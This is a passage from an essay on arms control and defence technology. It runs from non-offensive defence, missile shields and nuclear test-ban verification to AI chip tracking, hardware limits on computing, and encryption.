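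Ukraine's experience partly supports both sides of this argument. In early 2022 small groups of Ukrainian soldiers with portable anti-tank missiles helped stop Russian armoured columns outside Kyiv, although artillery did much of the damage. But strong defences also protect an invader that already holds territory. In 2023 Ukraine tried to retake occupied land in the south and made little progress against Russian minefields and trenches. A purely defensive army would have been even less able to retake it.

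### How far the idea reached Moscow

Non-offensive defence had little success with NATO but attracted interest in the Soviet Union. Western and Soviet researchers discussed it at meetings of the Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. In 1987 Boserup, the British economist Robert Neild, the American physicist Frank von Hippel and the German analyst Albrecht von Müller sent their ideas to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who replied. That May the Warsaw Pact declared that its doctrine was defensive and called for cuts that would leave neither alliance able to launch a surprise attack.

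On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years and ask for nothing in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Altogether, 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks would leave those three countries. Across eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, the cuts would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. Gorbachev also promised to pull back assault troops and river-crossing equipment, and to reorganise the divisions that stayed so they were clearly defensive.

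In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that activists and scientists made an important difference to Soviet arms policy, contrary to a common view that their influence was negligible and that the Reagan administration deserved the credit for ending the Cold War. Others have looked for the causes inside the Soviet Union. Snyder (1988) attributed the change in foreign policy to the need to reform the economy and to the interests of Gorbachev's main supporters, the intelligentsia. Economic trouble would have given the Soviet Union good reasons to disband tank divisions even if Danish peace researchers had no influence.

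These explanations are compatible. Snyder also observed that civilian defence intellectuals were gaining influence in Moscow, and they were the people most likely to have read the Western proposals. Economic need explains why Gorbachev wanted cuts, but not why he chose tanks, assault troops and bridging gear, since cutting almost anything would have saved money. That choice closely fits non-offensive defence, but it doesn't prove that the proposals influenced him, because Soviet generals already knew which of their forces NATO feared most and could have drawn up the same list. The researchers probably had more influence on what was cut than on the decision to cut.

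Sixteen NATO countries and six Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It set equal limits on the conventional weapons each alliance could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also limited how many any single country could hold, which mainly affected the Soviet Union.

| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
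| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The choice of weapons owed something to the same thinking. The negotiators' agreed aim was to remove the capacity for surprise attack and large-scale offensives, so they limited the equipment that armies use to seize ground quickly, including bridge-laying vehicles, which they capped at 740 in active units for each alliance. They set no limit on portable anti-tank missiles, mines or fortifications. But the ceilings gave the two alliances equal numbers, which NATO had wanted for its own reasons and which Boserup had argued were not enough. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks and organise them however it liked, and NATO did not adopt Afheldt's teams or any version of the spider web.

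The treaty worked well for some years. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the mid-1990s and let inspectors check, although the Soviet Union had moved much equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply, before signing. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO, so equal limits on two alliances no longer made sense. Russia also resented the rules on how much armour it could keep near the Caucasus. In 1999 the members agreed to replace the alliance limits with national ones, but NATO countries refused to ratify the changes until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO's members then suspended the treaty too.

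The limits made a surprise attack on western Europe much harder, but they protected Russia's smaller neighbours much less, because a force too small to reach the Rhine may still be large enough to invade Georgia.

### Why a shield can make a first strike more attractive

A missile shield can undermine nuclear deterrence, although it seems even more clearly defensive than a line of infantry, since an interceptor can destroy a missile but can't occupy a town. Nuclear states deter each other by being able to retaliate. If a country can be sure of hitting back after a surprise attack, its rival has no reason to launch one. A shield weakens that retaliation, and it works best after its owner has struck first.

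Suppose countries A and B each have 400 single-warhead nuclear missiles. A surprise attack by A would destroy 90% of B's missiles on the ground, leaving 40. A then builds a shield that can stop 50 missiles. The table shows how many of B's missiles would land on A.

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with 400 missiles | 400 | 350 |
| A attacks first and B retaliates with its last 40 | 40 | 0 |

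If B attacks first, A's shield hardly matters, because 350 warheads are still enough to destroy A. If A attacks first, the shield stops the few missiles B has left. So the shield does little to protect A from a Soviet-style mass attack, but it removes A's main reason not to attack. If both countries build shields, both lose that reason.

B knows this, and some of its possible responses are dangerous. It could plan to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack, which would make a false alarm much more likely to start a war. It could also build more missiles. To get 40 past A's 50 interceptors after a surprise attack, B needs 90 survivors, which at a 90% loss rate means having 900 missiles, 500 more than it has now. A safer response would be to put 50 more of its existing missiles where A can't find them, for instance on submarines.

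Real interceptors miss some of their targets. If each had a 50% chance of hitting, about 17 of the 40 missiles would still land, and few leaders would start a war expecting that. This is a good reply, and the best one, to the argument that a shield encourages its owner to attack, but it does less to reassure the rival. B's planners have to allow for the possibility that the interceptors work better than they seem to, or will in ten years, so a mediocre shield can drive an arms race without giving its owner much protection.

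A shield's effect also depends on the size of the other side's arsenal. A perfect shield of 50 interceptors would stop every missile from a country that had only ten, whoever attacked first. A shield of that size could therefore protect against North Korea or an accidental launch while barely affecting Russia's ability to retaliate. China and Britain, whose arsenals fall between North Korea's and Russia's, have more reason to worry. The location of the interceptors matters too. Those that protect only missile silos and command posts help a country retaliate, which makes it safer to wait in a crisis, whereas those that protect cities let it escape retaliation.

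In nuclear strategy, the labels "offensive" and "defensive" can therefore be misleading, because a submarine full of missiles aimed at cities may keep the peace while a system that shoots missiles down may endanger it. Nielsen includes missile shields and retaliatory forces among his examples of technologies that thoughtful people confidently classify in opposite ways.

### The 1972 treaty and Reagan's offer

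The Soviet Union at first rejected this reasoning. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit their missile defences. Kosygin answered indignantly that defence was moral and attack immoral. But a shield around Moscow was already spurring efforts to defeat it. The United States put several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet interceptors, and Britain later spent about £1 billion on modifying its small missile force to get past them.

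By 1972 the Soviet leaders had changed their minds. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built its site around missile silos in North Dakota and shut it within months of completion. Each country feared what the other could do behind a shield, so they agreed to hold back a protective technology, the reverse of what differential technological development normally recommends.

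Ronald Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation. In March 1983 he asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as Star Wars. In the same speech, Reagan recognised the main objection, that defences "paired with offensive systems" could look like part of an aggressive policy.

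Reagan responded by offering to share the technology with the Soviet Union. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines. The two leaders nearly agreed to get rid of all their ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev insisted on confining Star Wars research to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

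Reagan's offer to share the shield was meant to address the problem of access. If only the United States had the shield, the Soviet Union would have had to trust American intentions. But sharing it would have solved less than Reagan hoped. In the example above, two countries with identical shields and 400 missiles each both do better by striking first. Sharing the designs would also have shown the Soviet Union how to defeat the American version. Reagan had a stronger case when he described the shield as insurance for a world that had already abolished ballistic missiles, where it would guard against a country that had secretly kept a few. If disarmament had come first, neither country would have had enough missiles for a disarming strike. Gorbachev questioned the need for a shield once the missiles were gone.

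In 1985 Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze said that the Star Wars missile defence programme had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and that adding to it had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. Star Wars never met that standard. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on it in ten years without deploying a shield. The country left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons designed to get around missile defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, and cited the American withdrawal from the treaty as the reason for building them.

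### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the United States against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. Trump first put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to PBS's *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

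The plan has since become slower and, at least initially, narrower. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing systems to defend against small attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years.

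The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a system that broadly does what Trump's order asked for at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures are for different systems, because the Pentagon had not published its design and the budget analysts had to invent one. Interceptors in space account for about 60% of the analysts' total, because so many are needed. An interceptor has only three to five minutes to hit a missile while the missile's engines are burning, so it must already be nearby, in a low orbit, but a satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space*, the United States would need 7,800 in orbit to keep about 20 within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so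 keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites.

That works out at $743 billion for a layer that can engage ten missiles at a time, and a country can beat it by launching more than ten. Defense One (2026) reported an even less favourable estimate from Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, who put the cost of stopping five missiles at about $1 trillion over two decades. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) adds that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures. This part of Golden Dome fails Nitze's test badly. Guetlein has conceded that space-based interceptors may be too costly to build, though twelve companies have passed the first round of ground tests and flight tests should begin in 2027.

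Congress has given the programme about $24 billion so far, but further funding is uncertain. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget procedure and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senate appropriators objected to this in November 2026, proposed another $9.4 billion in ordinary funding and called for an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The programme's deputy director says it has already committed its 2026 money and remains on schedule for 2028.

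Russia and China have objected to missile defences in almost the same terms as the numerical example. In a joint statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), they accused unnamed nuclear states of preparing to strike first and then use missile defences against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also complained that Golden Dome ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons. The Miami Herald's *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* reports that they repeated the charge in May 2026, three months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2026), the two governments also endorsed a freeze at New START's limits.

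Their complaints are partly self-serving. Both have missile defences of their own, although *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) notes that neither has announced plans to defend its whole territory. China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly, and Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine. A power-seeking state that relies on such threats would oppose a shield even if the shield's owner were entirely peaceful, because the shield would weaken those threats. But a state that only wanted to protect itself would raise the same objection, so the objection is weak evidence of which kind of state is making it.

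How Russia and China will respond is still unclear. They could already overwhelm the Congressional Budget Office's design with a large attack, but the office thinks they might build more missiles anyway to make sure. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no limits on missiles or shields. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger nuclear powers must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, which is one small sign of movement.

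### What a rival can see

The infantry in Afheldt's design and the interceptors in Golden Dome are both useless for conquest by themselves, but either could support an attack if its owner also had offensive weapons. A shield becomes dangerous when its owner also has enough accurate missiles to destroy most of a rival's arsenal, and the United States has long had many accurate missiles. Afheldt wanted his infantry to replace the armoured divisions, so West Germany would have had nothing to combine it with. If West Germany had kept its tanks and added the infantry, the infantry would have freed the tanks to attack, much as Germany's western fortifications left it freer to act in central Europe in the 1930s. American armour and strike aircraft stationed in West Germany would have given Moscow the same worry, whatever the West Germans did with their own army.

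Rivals must also be able to see that an attack is impossible. Gorbachev's cuts could reassure NATO because tank divisions and bridging units are large, easy to count and take months to rebuild. A missile shield is harder to judge from outside. Satellites can count launch sites, as they did under the 1972 treaty, but how well the interceptors work depends on sensors and software that satellites cannot photograph. The Pentagon has kept Golden Dome's design so secret that the budget analysts got their first briefing in late September 2026, five days before they had to testify about it, according to *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026). Moscow and Beijing presumably know less than Congress does. They might accept a system built only for the first stage's small attacks if the United States agreed to stop there, but the United States has already announced the second stage.

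## Monitoring arms agreements, from nuclear tests to AI chips

Governments sometimes keep arming even though each would stop if it could be sure the others had stopped too. A technology that lets them check can therefore help the states that would keep an agreement, much as a more accurate test helps cooperators in the recognition model. For example, a state that wants a ban on nuclear tests can use seismographs to catch cheats, while a state that plans to cheat gains little from owning them. This advantage comes by nature, because it would remain even if every country had seismographs.

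### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Public alarm about radioactive fallout put a test ban on the agenda in the 1950s. A bomb that explodes in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect downwind. The only sign of an underground test that outsiders can detect may be a tremor, which could also come from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva for seven weeks to work out whether anyone could police a ban. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the West and the Soviet Union.

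Detecting an explosion was the easier part. Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, told the American National Security Council that the country's existing system would detect at least 90% of underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more, but could not identify them as nuclear. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

The Geneva scientists relied heavily on the first movement of the ground to identify an explosion. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every seismograph around it should register a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others. A clear pull at even one station therefore rules out an explosion. But in a small event the first movement is tiny, and background vibration can hide it.

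The scientists proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 manned stations on land and about ten ships. They also conceded that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents could look just like a deep underground explosion of about five kilotons, in a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

They had drawn their conclusions from a single underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. The United States set off several more in October 1958, and the new data showed that the network would identify fewer earthquakes than they had thought. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* proposed ways to make up some of the loss without adding manned stations, but warned that the sample of tests was still small. Other scientists calculated that a cheating country could muffle a bomb by setting it off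 in a large cavity. An American experiment confirmed this in 1966, when a small explosion in a salt cavern produced a signal about 70 times weaker than it would have in solid rock.

If a seismograph could not show what had caused a tremor, finding out required an on-site inspection. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could monitor the others from outside their territory, but it did not ban underground tests. According to Time's *Seismology*, underground tests were left out because the Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspections and seismographs could not reliably tell small tests from earthquakes.

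The doubts about seismographs now look exaggerated. Seismologists later concluded that the network designed in 1958, which was never built, would have far exceeded what governments in 1963 said they needed to monitor a full ban. The treaty ended most fallout, but testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after signing than before.

### What the network detects now

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, partly because they judged Soviet explosions by the geology of Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better, so a bomb there looks bigger on a distant seismograph than the same bomb in Nevada. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its explosions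 on site. The treaty took effect two years later, with new inspection rules. Better measurement helped clear the Soviet Union of a charge that was probably false, which is as useful to a cooperative actor as detecting a real violation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna runs more than 300 stations and laboratories. Most of the stations are seismic, and the rest detect sound waves in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or airborne radioactive particles and gases. Engineers designed the network to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere on earth, and in many regions it can detect much smaller ones. North Korea's first test, in 2006, released less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 seismic stations registered it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, which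 suggested that the explosion was nuclear rather than conventional.

A very small nuclear test, or a somewhat larger one in an underground cavity, might still escape detection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let members demand an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event, but only once it is in force. It has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Seismology has improved greatly since 1963 and a complete test ban is still not in force, so poor seismographs can't have been the only obstacle.

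### How much inspection a state can risk

A state may turn inspectors away even when it has nothing illegal to hide, because what they see may help their own government to attack, for example by showing where the defences are weak or where the leader sleeps. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason governments so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can give confidence that a state is not cheating without making it too vulnerable to attack.

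A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, illustrates the two limits. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. A state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile when 30 × (1 − *p*) is no more than 20 × *p*, which means *p* is at least 0.6. Suppose also that what the inspectors learn would let their government gain 50 × *p* from a surprise attack, and that it would lose 40 by attacking. Attacking isn't worthwhile when *p* is at most 0.8. Any inspection scheme with *p* between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore deters both cheating and attack.

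If the sites also hold more valuable secrets, so that the attack is worth 80 × *p*, inspection is safe only up to 0.5. No agreement is then possible, even if both states sincerely want one. Conversely, Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the suspected state could safely allow as much inspection as necessary.

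Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They didn't limit aircraft or land armies, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty worried that inspectors would find British stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level". In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could reveal how he was protected. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but many American officials took its obstruction as proof that it hadn't, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

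There are two ways to solve this problem, and the superpowers eventually used both. One is to monitor from outside the country. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear missiles in 1964 but did limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos. In the numerical example, this is as if satellites alone had raised *p* to 0.6.

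The other is to design an inspection that reveals less. In the early 1980s the two sides were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites at night. The United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower ones. American inspectors could monitor the gate of one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but not how the permitted ones were built. The Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals' secrecy was protecting incompetence more than military strength. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. But monitoring can only detect violations, not stop them, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of having built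 a banned missile.

The historical evidence consists largely of what officials said in negotiations, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can claim that it fears spying. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them would reveal too much for the other side to accept. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible by creating uncertainty, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

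### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

Unlike seismographs, nuclear reactors can be used to help make weapons. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share civilian atomic technology with the rest of the world under an international agency. The programme, known as Atoms for Peace, offered cooperating countries research reactors, fuel and training to reward peaceful conduct. It also led to the founding in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian material stays in civilian use.

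India shows how the bargain could go wrong. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor near Bombay, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised both countries that it would use these for peaceful purposes, but the deals predated the IAEA and gave nobody the right to check whether it did. The United States had also published the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and by 1974 it had trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists. India opened its own extraction plant in 1964.

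A reactor of this kind produces a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it generates over a day. Running at 40 megawatts for 250 days a year, it produces roughly nine kilograms a year. The device that India exploded under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 contained about six kilograms. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, like those American and Soviet engineers had been studying for digging canals, and so maintained that it had kept its word. Canada, which had warned India beforehand that it would not accept that argument, cut off nuclear cooperation.

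India was not obviously a power-seeking actor when it took delivery of the reactor. It then lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Reactors last for decades, and a supplier that judges a recipient correctly at delivery can still be wrong about what the recipient will want 18 years later.

After the test the main exporters began meeting in London, and in 1978 they published common rules requiring buyers to accept IAEA inspection of what they bought. The United States went further that year by requiring most buyers without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, including those they had built themselves. The other suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992. Under these safeguards, inspectors count fuel rods, seal stores and install cameras, then compare what they find with the country's own records. They cannot physically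 prevent a country from using its plutonium, but they can raise the alarm while the country is still extracting it.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss the others. Iraq accepted safeguards but secretly worked on a bomb at undeclared sites until 1991, after which the IAEA sought wider rights to look for undeclared work. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025), which uses nuclear power as one of its two cases, suggests why rules arrive this late. When a technology is new, states are uncertain about its effects and only a few have it, so they agree on little. By the time they can agree on more, industries and institutions have grown up around the early rules, and states mostly harden those rules.

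Most countries that received help under Atoms for Peace never built a bomb, and without the civilian trade many of them might never have let inspectors in. Even so, the suppliers should have settled the terms of inspection before Canada handed over the reactor. They did so only after it had produced the plutonium.

### Chips that report where they are

The specialised chips used to train and run AI systems pose a problem similar to that of reactors. The chips are valuable to hospitals but dangerous if some actors obtain them, and they look much the same whatever they are computing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit the military uses of such technologies without giving up the civilian ones. Large AI data centres are easier to find than a laboratory because of their size and power consumption, but the chips themselves are easy to smuggle.

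One proposal is to check roughly where each chip is by timing its replies to a server. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. A chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not nearer.

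The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device close to the server. A chip that stops replying may have broken down or been stolen, so a person still has to check. The reply also does not show what the chip is doing, or for whom.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay with Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia announced its own software for monitoring chips across data centres in December 2025, but three months later its trade association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports a mandate, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia has not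 confirmed this, and nobody put it in writing.

The United States Congress has considered the Chip Security Act since May 2025 as a way to enforce its export controls. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, such as location checks or "periodic" audits of data centres. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" allows inspections on a regular timetable, which would give those being inspected time to move incriminating items off-site. The objection seems fair, since nuclear inspectors learned to come at short notice.

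*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. By 9 December lawmakers had introduced a defence bill containing language from the act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law.

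The fullest assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET favours signal-based checks backed by physical inspection, and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the system's supporters have given too little attention to its shortcomings. It wants a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

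As it stands, the scheme is much closer to the suppliers' rules of 1978 than to the missile treaty of 1987. It would let the United States check where exported chips are without giving China a way to check what American companies do with theirs. A list of every chip's location could also be used to choose targets for sabotage or bombing, so a rival has good reason to refuse tracking even if it has smuggled nothing. One remedy, modelled on the sensor at the factory gate, would be for the server's operator to confirm only that a chip is inside an agreed region and keep its exact position secret.

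### Hardware that limits or records use

An AI agreement would probably have to cover how people use chips as well as where they keep them. Engineers have proposed putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that shows or resists tampering. The processor would check each job against agreed rules, such as a cap on the computing used for one model, and block any job that broke them. The chips' owner could keep everything else private. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, report an estimate that the most developed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, might still need "several years" of work.

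Recording what a chip does is less intrusive than blocking it. At random moments, a chip could store a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The owner would later give inspectors a log of the training, and they would rerun parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. If the owner had trained a forbidden model, a log of permitted training would not reproduce its fingerprints. The inspectors would need access to the model and its data, which few companies or armies would allow, so they would probably have to do the rerun in a sealed facility that released only whether the fingerprints matched.

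Patell and Guest point out that a suspicious rival needs to know two things: that the AI systems it knows about can't do what it fears, and that there are no others. Locks and logs help with the first. The second is the problem that inspectors in Iraq failed to solve before 1991, and solving it for AI might require tracking most large stocks of chips in a country. A rule built into the hardware can also fail to serve its purpose, because a model with no weapons skills may still be so good at general research that its owner can design weapons with its help.

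### Three signatures a week

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, suggests a much blunter control. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI is about to cause a catastrophe. Makers of industrial AI chips would fit each chip with a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

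The three bodies would publish one set of signatures a week. The signatures would not name any particular device, so each set would work on every chip or on none. The bodies could not keep their friends' chips running while shutting down everyone else's, and an army could not quietly obtain an exemption, as it could from a law. If people have to accept limits, Buterin would rather they applied to everyone. He contrasts this approach with export controls, which in his view assume that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and he thinks it would be risky for one country to race to dominate the rest.

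Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop the world's AI. That makes it hard to keep a dangerous system running by bribing or capturing one body, but it makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body independently failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be about 14%. A grace period of a few weeks would make such shutdowns rarer, but it would also delay an urgent pause. Requiring only two of the three signatures would let two captured bodies keep everything running.

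A hostile state could also use the scheme to switch off everyone else's AI and keep its own, by making its own chips without the component and gaining control of just one signing body. The equal footing that Buterin wants therefore depends on every major chipmaker taking part, and on inspectors who can confirm that they have. His plan includes random inspection, but it is still a proposal, and the Chip Security Act takes a different approach. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

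Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. It could allow time for other protections but would not replace them.

### Who holds the keys

The design of such hardware matters less than who controls it. If one government could approve chips individually, or secretly send new software to the component that checks the signatures, it could shut down a rival's hospitals and air defences along with its AI laboratories, or threaten to. Countries that had bought the chips to show good faith would be the most exposed, while those that had stayed out would be safe, so the monitoring system would favour the power-seeking actor over the cooperative ones.

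Patell and Guest consider the reverse situation, in which the leading country wants to prove that it will not abuse its lead. They imagine that the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and ask how it could persuade those countries beforehand not to attack out of fear. Promises and expensive gestures would do little to reassure them, because an aggressive government would make them too and then break its word once it was strong enough. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election.

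A deposit that the country loses if it breaks its word might work better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be worth at least as much as an aggressive government expected to gain by attacking, which could be an enormous amount. A government that strong might also take the chips back. Patell and Guest admit that such a scheme is far from current policy. They are more hopeful about ordinary levels of uncertainty, where rivals doubt both that the United States will get such power and that it would use it, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

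These devices can reassure both sides only if neither has to take the other's word that the hardware works as claimed. Rivals could develop the hardware together, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether that would be safe. It compares four areas of research by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, leak secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. It finds verification and shared protocols the most suitable. Its precedents include the Joint Verification Experiment and the United States' decision in the early 1960s to share the basic design of its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, which was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs.

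Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The country being observed may inspect the aircraft before it takes off, or insist on supplying its own. A similar procedure would suit AI hardware. Each side could pick chips at random from every batch, take them apart in its own laboratory to look for hidden circuits, and install the rest.

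## Strong encryption

A chip that signs its replies to a server uses cryptography to prove who sent them. Encryption is the branch of cryptography that keeps messages secret. It has perhaps the best claim of any technology to favour cooperative actors by nature, because encrypting a message takes very little computing power, while reading it without the key can take more than any government could obtain. A power-seeking state can encrypt its own messages too, but that doesn't help it read anyone else's.

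### Why hiding is cheaper than searching

An encryption key is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1. If an attacker has no better method than trying every key, one extra bit doubles the work, because every old key could now end in either a 0 or a 1. At a trillion guesses a second, a full search takes this long:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 20 hours |
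| 80 bits | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | about 10¹⁹ years |

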